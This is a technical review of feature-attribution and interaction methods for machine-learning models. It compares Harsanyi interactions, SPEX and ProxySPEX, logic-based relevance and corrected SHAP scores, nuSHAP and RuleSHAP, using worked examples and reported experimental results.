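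Zhang and colleagues prove that the terms can match the network's output on every masked version of the input. The same is true of any function, even a random one, because there are at least as many terms as masked versions (1,024 for an input with ten parts). Their testable claim is that a few terms are enough. They tested image classifiers on 1,000 images, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a classifier of 3D shapes on 100 motorbikes. Out of about 2,000 possible terms (about 1,000 for the shapes), the average number with a noticeable effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. This is real compression, but they measured it on the same masked inputs that they had used to fit the terms.

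They also explain why the terms should be few. If a network's average confidence rises steadily as more parts become visible, the number of large terms has an upper bound. The "exactly one" model fails this condition because its output rises from 0 to 10 and then falls back to 0. The bound also depends on how far positive and negative terms cancel, which Zhang and colleagues measured in real networks but did not derive. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) relies on the same observation to answer the objection about exponentially many terms, reporting that most dividends in trained networks are close to zero.

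Small errors in the outputs can also add up to a large error in a dividend. Computing the dividend of a ten-word set means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error of the same size, the error in the dividend is 32 times as large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* acknowledges that slight noise can significantly change the larger interactions, and describes a step that learns to remove the noise.

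### From one input to a whole class

Each of these accounts explains a single input. For example, *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) draws a logical model of how the language model Qwen-2.5-7B completes one sentence about OpenAI's first "generative pre-trained" model with the word "transformer". The diagram does not describe how Qwen-2.5-7B completes other sentences.

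Zhang and colleagues reply that the same interactions recur across inputs. They divided 50 photographs of people wearing glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and listed the 100 interactions that occurred most often. On average, the list contained 83.0 per cent of the noticeable interactions in a photograph. For 100 motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7 per cent. This is far more overlap than chance would give, since a list of 100 contains about a tenth of the possible interactions. However, the images in each set came from one category and had matching parts, which free text lacks.

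Interactions that recur are still not quite rules. An interaction between the left eye and the nose means that the network responds when both are visible in this photograph, whatever they look like. For a loan applicant with an income of 31,400, an interaction refers to that exact income. A rule would need a range, such as "income above 30,000", which the interaction does not supply. This problem does not arise in the running model because its features take only two values.

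Larger interactions also seem less dependable. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers of the same design on separate halves of a dataset and checked which interactions appeared in both. Shared interactions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the total effect for single parts, but only about a third for sets of six parts. If this holds more widely, rules with many conditions are the most likely to reflect accidents of the training data.

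The interactions also still depend on a baseline. To mask a word, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a vector meant to carry no information, and a different replacement could give different interactions. In the main image tests, they masked only the ten most active of 25 patches and kept the other 15 visible. They accept that their account is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes, and present it as a concise way to look at that function.

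### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Running a model on every combination of ten phrases takes 1,024 runs, but a 100-word film review has about 10³⁰ combinations of words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), developed by Kang and colleagues, finds interactions in texts of around a thousand words without testing every combination. One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. SPEX reports "never fails" as an interaction, since "fails" is positive only because "never" precedes it.

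SPEX describes the output as a sum of parity terms, which is the Fourier transform for yes/no variables. Each term adds a fixed amount if an even number of the words in its set are visible and subtracts it if the number is odd. SPEX chooses its masks so that most of the large terms fall into separate groups. It then changes the masks systematically, and the pattern of sign changes in a group identifies the words in its dominant term, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message in a noisy signal. The method needs about 16,000 runs for ten words and 43,000 for a thousand. Kang and colleagues chose parity terms because errors stay small in this form, and they convert the result into dividends or Shapley values afterwards.

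They tested how well each explanation predicts a model's output when random words or sentences are missing from the input. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. The first two rows below are for a small model that classifies film reviews, and the third is for a language model that answers questions about several documents.

| Test | SPEX | Faith-Shap, up to pairs | LIME | SHAP |
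|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 32 to 63 words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on 32 to 63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

Kang and colleagues do not find SHAP's poor scores surprising, because Shapley values have to add up to the model's output only for the full text. LIME is the fairer comparison because it fits a weighted sum to masked texts. On the questions, a variant of Faith-Shap that counts all masks equally beat SPEX, with a score of 0.59.

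Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle, but they did not test this explanation by changing the four words. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX assigned negative effects to much of the puzzle's last sentence, which is about physical strain. Removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, which supports the finding, although for one puzzle only.

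ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees, which take little compute to analyse. This works well when large interactions come with smaller ones nested inside them. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, dropping one feature from a leading interaction left another leading interaction more than 80 per cent of the time.

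This nesting may partly reflect the use of parity terms, because a single long rule can also produce nested parity terms. The rule "if A, B and C, then 10" has one dividend, but written in parity terms it has eight of equal size, one for every subset of the three conditions, including the empty one. These terms are perfectly nested, even though no condition or pair of conditions has any effect on its own.

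Butler and colleagues warn that boosted trees do worse on interactions that are not nested. They also warn that, as with any surrogate, if the trees approximate the language model badly, the interactions ProxySPEX finds may not represent the model's reasoning. When the approximation is good, the interactions can also help decide which parts of a model to remove. Butler and colleagues treated a language model's attention heads as features and used the interactions to remove the least important ones. Accuracy on history questions fell less than when they chose heads by individual scores.

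### Interactions and the rules that people state

Even an accurate list of interactions may be hard to read. In Butler and colleagues' tests, about 200 terms were needed to match the accuracy of the full list. For reviews of only 8 to 15 words, SPEX used an average of 370 terms. Parity terms also make unnatural explanations, since few people would explain a review's rating by whether an even number of certain words appears in it. Converting the terms to dividends gives ordinary conjunctions but makes some simple statements long, such as "none of A, B and C", which becomes a constant and seven dividends with alternating signs.

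Both teams accept that this is a limitation. Butler and colleagues write that interactions are "more difficult to parse than marginal alternatives", and Kang and colleagues call for better visualisation. Neither team tested whether people understand the output. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX matched them better than other interaction methods. The score is the share of an interaction's sentences that the annotators marked. A set containing only one marked sentence and nothing else gets full credit, so a good score does not show that SPEX found the right combination.

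Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a similar objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. They point out that the annotations were a flat set with no logical structure, and write that complex combinations of words remain hard for researchers to interpret. Bin Yu also co-wrote both SPEX papers, so the objection does not come from a rival.

They contrast SPEX with iterative random forests, an earlier method from Yu's group that looks for interactions in biology. It repeatedly grows a random forest, favouring the features that mattered most in the previous round. It then looks for features that often occur on the same path through a tree, and keeps the combinations that recur when it resamples the data. In a study of fruit fly embryos, existing experiments supported 80 per cent of the method's 20 highest-ranked pairs. In a study of a heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed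 four of the five genes and gene combinations that the method suggested.

This comparison suggests that people can use interactions when each feature has a meaning of its own. A biologist can test whether two named genes act together, but if "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" jointly lower a score, someone still has to work out what the words have in common. Iterative random forests also take their interactions from tree paths, which include thresholds, so they start much closer to rules than SPEX does.

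## When Shapley scores and logical relevance disagree

An analyst who already knows a model's rule can use it to check importance scores, although the scores do not reveal the rule. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva did this with small models and found some in which SHAP gives 0 to the only feature that determines the output and a positive score to a feature that has no effect on it. Their calculations are correct, but their conclusion that SHAP is misleading also depends on an assumption about what an importance score should measure.

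### Abductive explanations and relevance

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, write sufficiency in the strict sense as a formula. For a model f and an input v, a set of features S is sufficient when this holds:

for every possible input x, if x_S = v_S, then f(x) = f(v)

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. When outputs are numbers, the analyst can choose a tolerance δ and treat outputs within δ of f(v) as the same.

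A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could be changed, with the others held fixed, to get a different output. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise the output could change without changing any of the features that guarantee it. A feature that occurs in some explanation of one kind also occurs in some explanation of the other, so either kind is enough to decide whether a feature is relevant.

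For the running model, "if A and B, then 10; otherwise 0", the explanations are:

| Input | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 10 | {A, B} | {A} and {B} | A and B |
| A true, B false | 0 | {B} | {B} | B |
| A false, B true | 0 | {A} | {A} | A |
| A false, B false | 0 | {A} and {B} | {A, B} | A and B |

An analyst can find one abductive explanation by fixing every feature and then releasing them one at a time, fixing a feature again if releasing it lets the output change. Testing whether the output can change is the hard part because the test covers every possible input. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) reports that fast algorithms exist for decision trees. Random forests are hard in theory but manageable in practice, and neural networks have become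 partly manageable only in recent years.

### Zero credit for the feature that settles the output

The argument against SHAP is that an importance score should be 0 for irrelevant features and for no others, and that SHAP values break this requirement and so mislead people about which features matter. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, state the requirement as a formal property that any game for explaining models should have.

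They support the second step with a decision tree on two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees the output of 1, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not, because the output would be 1.5 if x₁ were 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

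The SHAP values come from these expected outputs:

| Known features | None | x₁ | x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. x₂ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP thus gives all the credit to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the output when x₁ = 1.

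The score of x₂ can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives x₁ a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ a SHAP value of α. With α = 100, the two outputs are −599 and 201, and x₂ gets a score of 100, although the prediction for (1, 1) is still 1 and x₁ still guarantees it. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to the expected values in SHAP's game, which include outputs for inputs that have little to do with the prediction.

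The problem remains with other common games. The features are independent, so the conditional and marginal games are identical. In the baseline game, with (0, 0) as the reference input, x₁ gets a score of 0.5 and the irrelevant x₂ gets 1.

Létoffé and colleagues also describe a classifier with three features in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley score of 0 and the other two have scores of 0.083 and −0.5. This example is less convincing if its classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, are only labels, because Shapley scores are computed from averages of the model's outputs, and an average of labels has no meaning. That objection does not apply to the regression tree, because its outputs are quantities.

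### Continuous models

Létoffé and colleagues also constructed models with continuous features and outputs, to check whether the problem came from the tree's output jumping between a few fixed values. In one model, both features are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. When x₁ is at least 0.5, the output is x₁. When x₁ is lower, the output is x₂ + 1 if x₂ is at least 0.5, and x₂ − 2 otherwise.

For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.5 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. The SHAP values are therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Yet a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the amount of that increase, while changing x₂ has no effect on the output.

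That model still jumps at x₁ = 0.5. Another has no jumps at all. Its features range from 0 to 2, and its formula, in a simplified form and for a positive α, depends on which side of 1 each feature lies:

| | x₂ at most 1 | x₂ at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 1 | x₁ | x₁ + 28α(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ at least 1 | x₁ + 4α(x₁ − 1) | x₁ + 4α(x₁ − 1)(2 − x₂) |

When x₁ = 1, every term with α disappears and the output is 1, whatever x₂ is. For other values of x₁, these terms lower the overall average to 1 − α but raise the average for inputs with x₂ = 1 to 1 + α. At (1, 1), x₁ therefore adds α if it comes first and subtracts α if it comes second, so its SHAP value is again 0. The SHAP value of x₂ is α.

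This model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers link this property to robustness against small malicious changes to the input, so a model can be robust in this sense and still have SHAP values that conflict with relevance. Létoffé and colleagues add that the conflict can arise in models that are differentiable any number of times.

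### Whether importance should follow relevance

A simple linear model is a counterexample to one of the two parts of the first premise. Suppose the model's output is x₁, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. For an input with x₁ = 1, x₁ is the only relevant feature, but its SHAP value is 0 because 1 is its average value. This is sensible, since SHAP measures how each feature moves the prediction away from the average. Similarly, if a linear model scores applicants on income alone, income has a SHAP value of 0 for an applicant with an average income.

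The other part, that irrelevant features should get 0, fails in the running model. When A is true and B is false, A is irrelevant but has a SHAP value of +1.25. Suppose the model awards a grant of 10 to people who have a low income (A) and have sent in a form (B). Someone with a low income who has not sent the form gets nothing, and the missing form alone guarantees this. But her low income raises the expected grant from 2.5 to 5 when nothing else is known. It is also why she would get the grant if she sent the form.

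The strongest reply to the argument is that relevance identifies the values that guarantee an output, while SHAP measures how each value moves an expectation, so a feature can matter to one and not the other. Marques-Silva rejects such a role for irrelevant features, which he calls "absolutely unimportant". In his example, a model outputs 1 if at least one of four features is 1, and only x₄ is 1 in the input. While x₄ stays at 1, changing the other three cannot alter the output, so he sees no reason to add them to an explanation. If each feature is 1 half the time, SHAP gives x₄ about +0.234 and each of the others about −0.057. The negative scores are reasonable as a measure of expectations, since each 0 makes an output of 1 less likely, and x₄ still ranks first.

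The reply is less successful for the two-feature tree. A reader who sees a score of 0 for x₁ would be unlikely to guess that x₁ determines the output. The score is 0 because contributions of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel, not because x₁ has no effect. The dummy axiom does not imply that a feature with a score of 0 never changes anything. However, according to Létoffé and colleagues, work from 2010 did interpret 0 as no contribution when it proposed the game that SHAP later adopted. The counterexamples refute that interpretation, although they do not contradict SHAP's own guarantee.

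Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence, from a 2025 work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik. He and Shaposhnik accept that SHAP has limitations but point to its wide use and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Others have suggested asking subject experts to check SHAP's results, which Létoffé's group considers error-prone for complex models.

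The third step, that SHAP misleads people, is partly a matter of definition, because these papers call a score "misleading" if it breaks the first premise. Whether readers actually draw false conclusions has to be tested empirically, and probably depends on whether they know that SHAP explains departures from an average.

Relevance also depends on choices such as the tolerance δ. In the two-feature tree, an output of 1.5 counts as different from 1 only if δ is below 0.5. If δ is 0.6, fixing x₂ at 1 is also sufficient, because the output can then only be 1 or 1.5. Both features become relevant, although the model is the same.

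### A game based on sufficiency

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva do not reject the Shapley value itself. They keep the formula and replace SHAP's game with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The results are called corrected SHAP scores. Suppose we fix the features one at a time in random order. A feature's corrected score is the probability that fixing it makes the output certain when it wasn't already. Game theorists have used the same calculation since 1954, under the name Shapley–Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

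In the two-feature tree, the output for (1, 1) becomes certain when x₁ is fixed, in either order, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The running model has these scores:

| Input | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | Corrected score of A | Corrected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | +3.75 | +3.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A true, B false | +1.25 | −3.75 | 0 | 1 |
| A false, B true | −3.75 | +1.25 | 1 | 0 |
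| A false, B false | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The corrected score satisfies the first premise for every model. Any set of features sufficient to determine the output contains an abductive explanation. If feature i is irrelevant, that explanation does not include i, so the set is still sufficient without i. Adding an irrelevant feature therefore never makes a set sufficient, and its score is always 0. A relevant feature belongs to some abductive explanation. In any order that begins with the rest of that explanation, followed immediately by the feature, adding the feature makes the set sufficient, so its score is positive.

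The scores also depend only on which inputs get the same output as the input being explained. Replacing −0.5 and 1.5 with −599 and 201 in the tree does not change the scores. The game therefore works even when the classes are names rather than numbers and so have no expected value.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a smaller change, in which v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed. An analyst can compute these scores by running the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 for "same prediction" and 0 for "different". They tested the change on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than some relevant feature for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The modified version can still give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. When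 A is true and B is false in the running model, A is irrelevant but gets −0.125, while B gets 0.375. A's score is negative because knowing that A is true makes an output of 0 less likely.

### What the corrected scores leave out

SHAP values for the input with A true and B false add up to −2.5, the difference between the output of 0 and the average of 2.5. The corrected scores add up to 1, as they do for every prediction of a non-constant model. The corrected scores do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. If the example model returned 10 million instead of 10, its corrected scores would be the same.

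The corrected scores also do not add up across models. The running model is the sum of one model that outputs 10 if A and another that outputs −10 if A and not B. When both conditions are true, A alone guarantees the first model's output, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. B alone guarantees the second model's output of 0, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. Each condition's scores sum to 1, but each condition gets only 0.5 in the running model. The Shapley axioms still hold for the sufficiency game, including additivity for sums of games, but adding two models does not add their sufficiency games. It does add the games that SHAP uses, so an analyst explaining an ensemble of trees can sum the trees' SHAP values but not their corrected scores.

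Probability has no role in the corrected scores either. Suppose the running model also outputs 10 whenever a third condition C holds, and C holds for one input in a million. When A is true and both B and C are false, the output of 0 is certain only if both B and C are fixed. The corrected scores therefore give B and C 0.5 each, while SHAP gives C less than 0.00001 in absolute value. A one-in-a-million exception may well deserve this much attention in a safety check, but it mostly distracts someone who wants to know why an ordinary application failed, as do the long rules needed to exclude every exception.

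The corrected scores do not recover the model's logical form, although they come from a logical definition. When A and B are both true, each gets 0.5 in all four models compared earlier: "and", "or", "exactly one" and the additive model. Each feature's average score over the four inputs is also 0.5 in every model. The abductive explanations themselves do distinguish "and" from "or" when both features are true. The only explanation for "and" is {A, B}, while "or" has two, {A} and {B}. Turning these explanations into one number per feature removes that difference.

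The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Both are easy to compute from a table of every input and its output, but such tables grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Power indices and formal feature attribution

A prediction can have many abductive explanations. For example, if a model outputs 1 when at least ten of 20 conditions hold, and all 20 hold, then any ten of them form an abductive explanation, giving 184,756 in total. Several researchers have therefore proposed summarising the explanations as scores.

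Biradar and co-authors, in a paper at AAAI 2024, used three indices of this kind, two of them designed to measure voting power. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature. The Deegan–Packel index gives every explanation an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among its features. The third, responsibility, is 1 divided by the number of features in the smallest explanation that contains the feature. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey's formal feature attribution is the proportion of abductive explanations that contain the feature, so it ranks features in the same order as Holler–Packel.

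The methods differ when explanations have different lengths. Take a model that outputs 10 if A holds, or if B and C both hold, with each condition true half the time. When all three hold, the abductive explanations are {A} and {B, C}, and the scores are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
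| Corrected SHAP score | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SHAP value | 2.08 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Formal feature attribution gives A and B the same score because each appears in one of the two explanations, even though A alone is enough to settle the output and B needs C. Of the logical methods, the corrected score favours A most strongly, because it counts all the orders in which A settles the output, including those where B or C comes first.

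All the logical methods give 0 to irrelevant features, so relevance alone is no reason to prefer one of them. Létoffé and colleagues prefer the corrected score because it is a Shapley value and the others are not. This reason is weaker than it sounds because additivity, one of the Shapley axioms, has no direct meaning for scores restricted to sufficiency games. The sum of two such games can have a worth of 2, so it may not be a sufficiency game. The choice depends more on whether someone wants to count minimal explanations, favour short ones or measure how often a feature completes a sufficient set.

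### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

nuSHAP is a program that estimates corrected scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues introduced it in a preprint in January 2025, and the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues repeats the same experiments. The program draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. The number of orders is large enough to keep the error of a score below 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5 per cent.

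However, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. It accepts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. The test is therefore fast and works with any model, but a small sample can make a set look sufficient when it isn't. If the sample for the running model lacks the one combination that outputs 10, every sampled input has the same output as the case where A is true and B is false. Even the empty set then passes the test, and B's score falls from 1 to 0. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are exact for the data but may not be for the model.

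They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten datasets of tables and on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They used 50 inputs from each table and 20 images. nuSHAP received the same sampled inputs that SHAP had used. For each prediction, they ranked the features by both methods and measured the agreement with rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the lists. With their settings, the overlap is

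A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + A₄/16 + A₅/32

where A_d is the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common. The table gives the mean overlap with the ranking by absolute SHAP value. The column for chance is a calculation of what two random rankings would average under this formula.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
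| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
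| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The results do not support the conclusion in both papers that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. The mean overlap is above chance on all ten tables, and on iris it is close to the maximum. Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1 on corral and mux6, but it cannot, because the weights in the formula add up to only 0.97. On iris, with four features, they add up to 0.94. The highest overlaps reported on corral and iris equal these limits, so the two rankings probably matched completely for some inputs.

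The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from the corral and mux6 datasets. Each has six yes/no features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them. The researchers also used the SHAP software's exact method. Estimation error can therefore explain little of the disagreement, which must come mainly from how the two games are defined.

The MNIST result is much harder to interpret. nuSHAP tested sufficiency on about 2,930 sampled inputs per image, a tiny fraction of the possible images, so many sets of pixels may have passed only because the sample included no counterexample. The scores for the 784 pixels add up to at most 1, so they average no more than 0.0013, which is below the permitted error of 0.0015. If the total is spread over many pixels, the order of the top five could be largely noise.

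Low overlap shows only that two rankings differ. Marques-Silva and colleagues infer that SHAP was misleading in almost all their tests, but this conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is correct. Someone who wants to know how features moved a prediction away from the average could take the same figures as evidence against nuSHAP. A neutral test would need a task whose answer doesn't depend on either method, such as predicting which change to an input will alter the output.

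nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets, including most of the slow ones, and never took more than three seconds longer than SHAP. It started from inputs that SHAP had already sampled, so its times may leave out part of the cost of running it alone.

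## Using Shapley values to steer the search for rules

Sovrano's RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to guide its search for rules. The features in a model's actual rules only need to get larger aggregate scores than the other features, even if the values do not match logical relevance on every input. The method follows RuleFit's outline, but aggregate SHAP values influence both which features the trees use and which rules are kept. In Sovrano's tests, RuleSHAP ranked the correct rule first almost twice as often as RuleFit. The tests do not show that the Shapley axioms caused this improvement.

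### Turning text into a table

Sovrano designed the method for language models, whose inputs and outputs are text. A condition such as x₂ < 0.7 needs numbers, so he first describes every text with a few scores. The inputs are requests to explain a topic, such as air pollution. The language model under study rates web texts about each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties:

- how conceptually dense, technically complicated, common, socially controversial, unambiguous and interdisciplinary they are
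- how much they vary by place and over time
- how positive, negative and neutral they are.

Dividing the ratings by 5 gives scores from 0.2 to 1. The model's explanation of the topic is also scored, with simple formulas for its length in characters and its Gunning–Fog index, a measure of how hard a text is to read. Separate language-processing models estimate its sentiment and subjectivity. The language model under study also rates the explanation for slanted framing, oversimplification and information overload.

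The result is a table with one row per topic, which any rule-extraction method for numerical data can use. But the rules can only use the 11 properties, so if a model treats topics about one country differently, no rule can express this directly. Sovrano accepts that someone has to choose the properties in advance. The ratings also depend somewhat on the wording of the prompt. In a check on 80 topics, ratings from reworded prompts were identical 87.5 per cent of the time and almost always differed by at most one point.

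### SHAP values from nearest neighbours

To calculate v(S), SHAP keeps some of a topic's scores and replaces the others. The resulting row of scores may describe a topic that does not exist, such as one that is both very positive and very negative, and a language model cannot take a row of scores as input. Sovrano therefore uses the output recorded for the real topic with the nearest scores.

Eleven ratings from 1 to 5 have about 49 million possible combinations, but Sovrano had only 4,179 to 10,544 topics per model, so most new rows match no topic and need the nearest one as a substitute. He gives no bound on the error this causes. In about 23 per cent of the 24,576 altered rows he examined, several topics were equally near. Picking one instead of averaging them changed the subjectivity score by only 0.012 to 0.030. This shows that the choice among tied topics matters little, but not that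 the nearest topic is a good substitute.

The lookup also changes the game, and therefore the Shapley values. In the earlier example, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, with both equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, and each is equally near the two rows that do. If the lookup picks one of those two at random, the average output is 0.5. Fixing x₁ at 1 therefore gives an expected output of 0.75, and so does fixing x₂ at 1. The expected output is 0.5 with nothing fixed and 1 with both fixed, so each feature gets 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂ and x₂ got 0 in the marginal game.

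The Shapley axioms hold for the lookup game, but the game describes the table of recorded outputs more than it describes the language model. Some misplaced credit is acceptable in a search for rules. Although giving weight to x₂ wastes part of the search, the search can still find the rule on x₁.

### How the weights guide the trees

For each feature i, let mᵢ be the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all topics and sᵢ their standard deviation. The feature's weight is

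ρᵢ = (mᵢ + sᵢ) / Σⱼ (mⱼ + sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all features, so the weights add up to 1. The standard deviation helps features that matter a great deal for a few inputs. Take the version of the running model in which A is true for half of the inputs and B for 90 per cent. The mean absolute SHAP values are 4.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so the means alone would give A 83 per cent of the weight. The standard deviations are 0.75 and about 1.42, and adding them reduces A's weight to 69 per cent and raises B's from 17 to 31 per cent.

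Sovrano chose this formula because it ranked the features of his planted rules higher than the mean or the maximum did. He then tested RuleSHAP on the same planted rules, so this may give it a slight advantage over the other methods.

The next step uses XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to grow 300 trees with up to five levels of questions. According to its documentation, XGBoost can draw a new random selection of features at each level of a tree, and the user can set each feature's chance of selection. Sovrano selects 1/11 of the features, which is one feature, at each level and uses the SHAP weights as the chances. XGBoost then tries every possible threshold for that feature, but it cannot choose a different feature.

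Suppose the running model has nine further features that it ignores. If all 11 features are equally likely to be drawn, a tree has a 2/121 chance of drawing A and B at its first two levels, in either order, which is about five trees in 300. If SHAP gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each, about 150 of the 300 trees draw both. The difference matters because a tree that draws an ignored feature first will often add a useless condition to the rule.

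The weights can also help with interactions that ordinary tree growing misses. In the model that outputs 10 if exactly one of A and B holds, neither A nor B alone improves the prediction. Ordinary tree growing chooses the first split that most improves the prediction, so it has no basis for choosing A or B over a feature the model ignores. SHAP gives A and B all the weight, so a tree starts with one of them if it can split at all. XGBoost needs some reduction in error to make a split, but chance variation in real data usually provides a little. Once the tree has split on A, splitting on B captures the whole pattern.

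### Selecting and ranking the rules

RuleSHAP selects rules with a weighted form of LASSO. It chooses the rule weights w that minimise

½ · (sum of squared errors) + α · Σ |w_r| / (ρ_r + ε)

Here ρ_r is the average SHAP weight of the features in rule r, α sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Rules built from features with larger SHAP weights therefore have a smaller penalty. If A and B each have a SHAP weight of 0.5 and C has none, the penalty per unit of rule weight is about 2α for "A and B" and about 3α for "A and B and C". For a rule on C alone, it is α/ε, which is very large.

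Averaging can also work against a correct conjunction. If A has a SHAP weight of 0.6 and B has 0.2, the penalty per unit of weight is about 1.67α for the rule "A" and 2.5α for "A and B". The penalty then favours leaving out B even when the model requires both conditions.

Finally, RuleSHAP ranks the remaining rules by the absolute value of w. RuleFit also accounts for how many cases a rule covers, so a rule with a weight of 10 that applies to 1 per cent of cases scores about 1.0, while a rule with a weight of 3 that applies to half of them scores 1.5. Sovrano drops this adjustment because an unwanted behaviour may affect only a few topics. But a chance pattern in a few topics can then also rank high, and his XGBoost settings allow a branch with only four topics.

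### A test with planted rules

Nobody knows the true rules behind a language model's style, so Sovrano planted some. A program checked each topic's ratings and, when they met a condition, added an instruction to the model's prompt. He used three sets of instructions:

- If commonality is at most 4, explain the topic in a single sentence. Otherwise, write several paragraphs.
- If commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, write several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, also use subjective, negative framing.
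- Follow the second set and, if interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5, also use convoluted language.

An instruction can affect several measured outputs, such as length and information overload. The three sets give 14 pairs of a trigger and an output (3, 5 and 6 respectively). Sovrano tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. The topics were climate action, health and gender equality.

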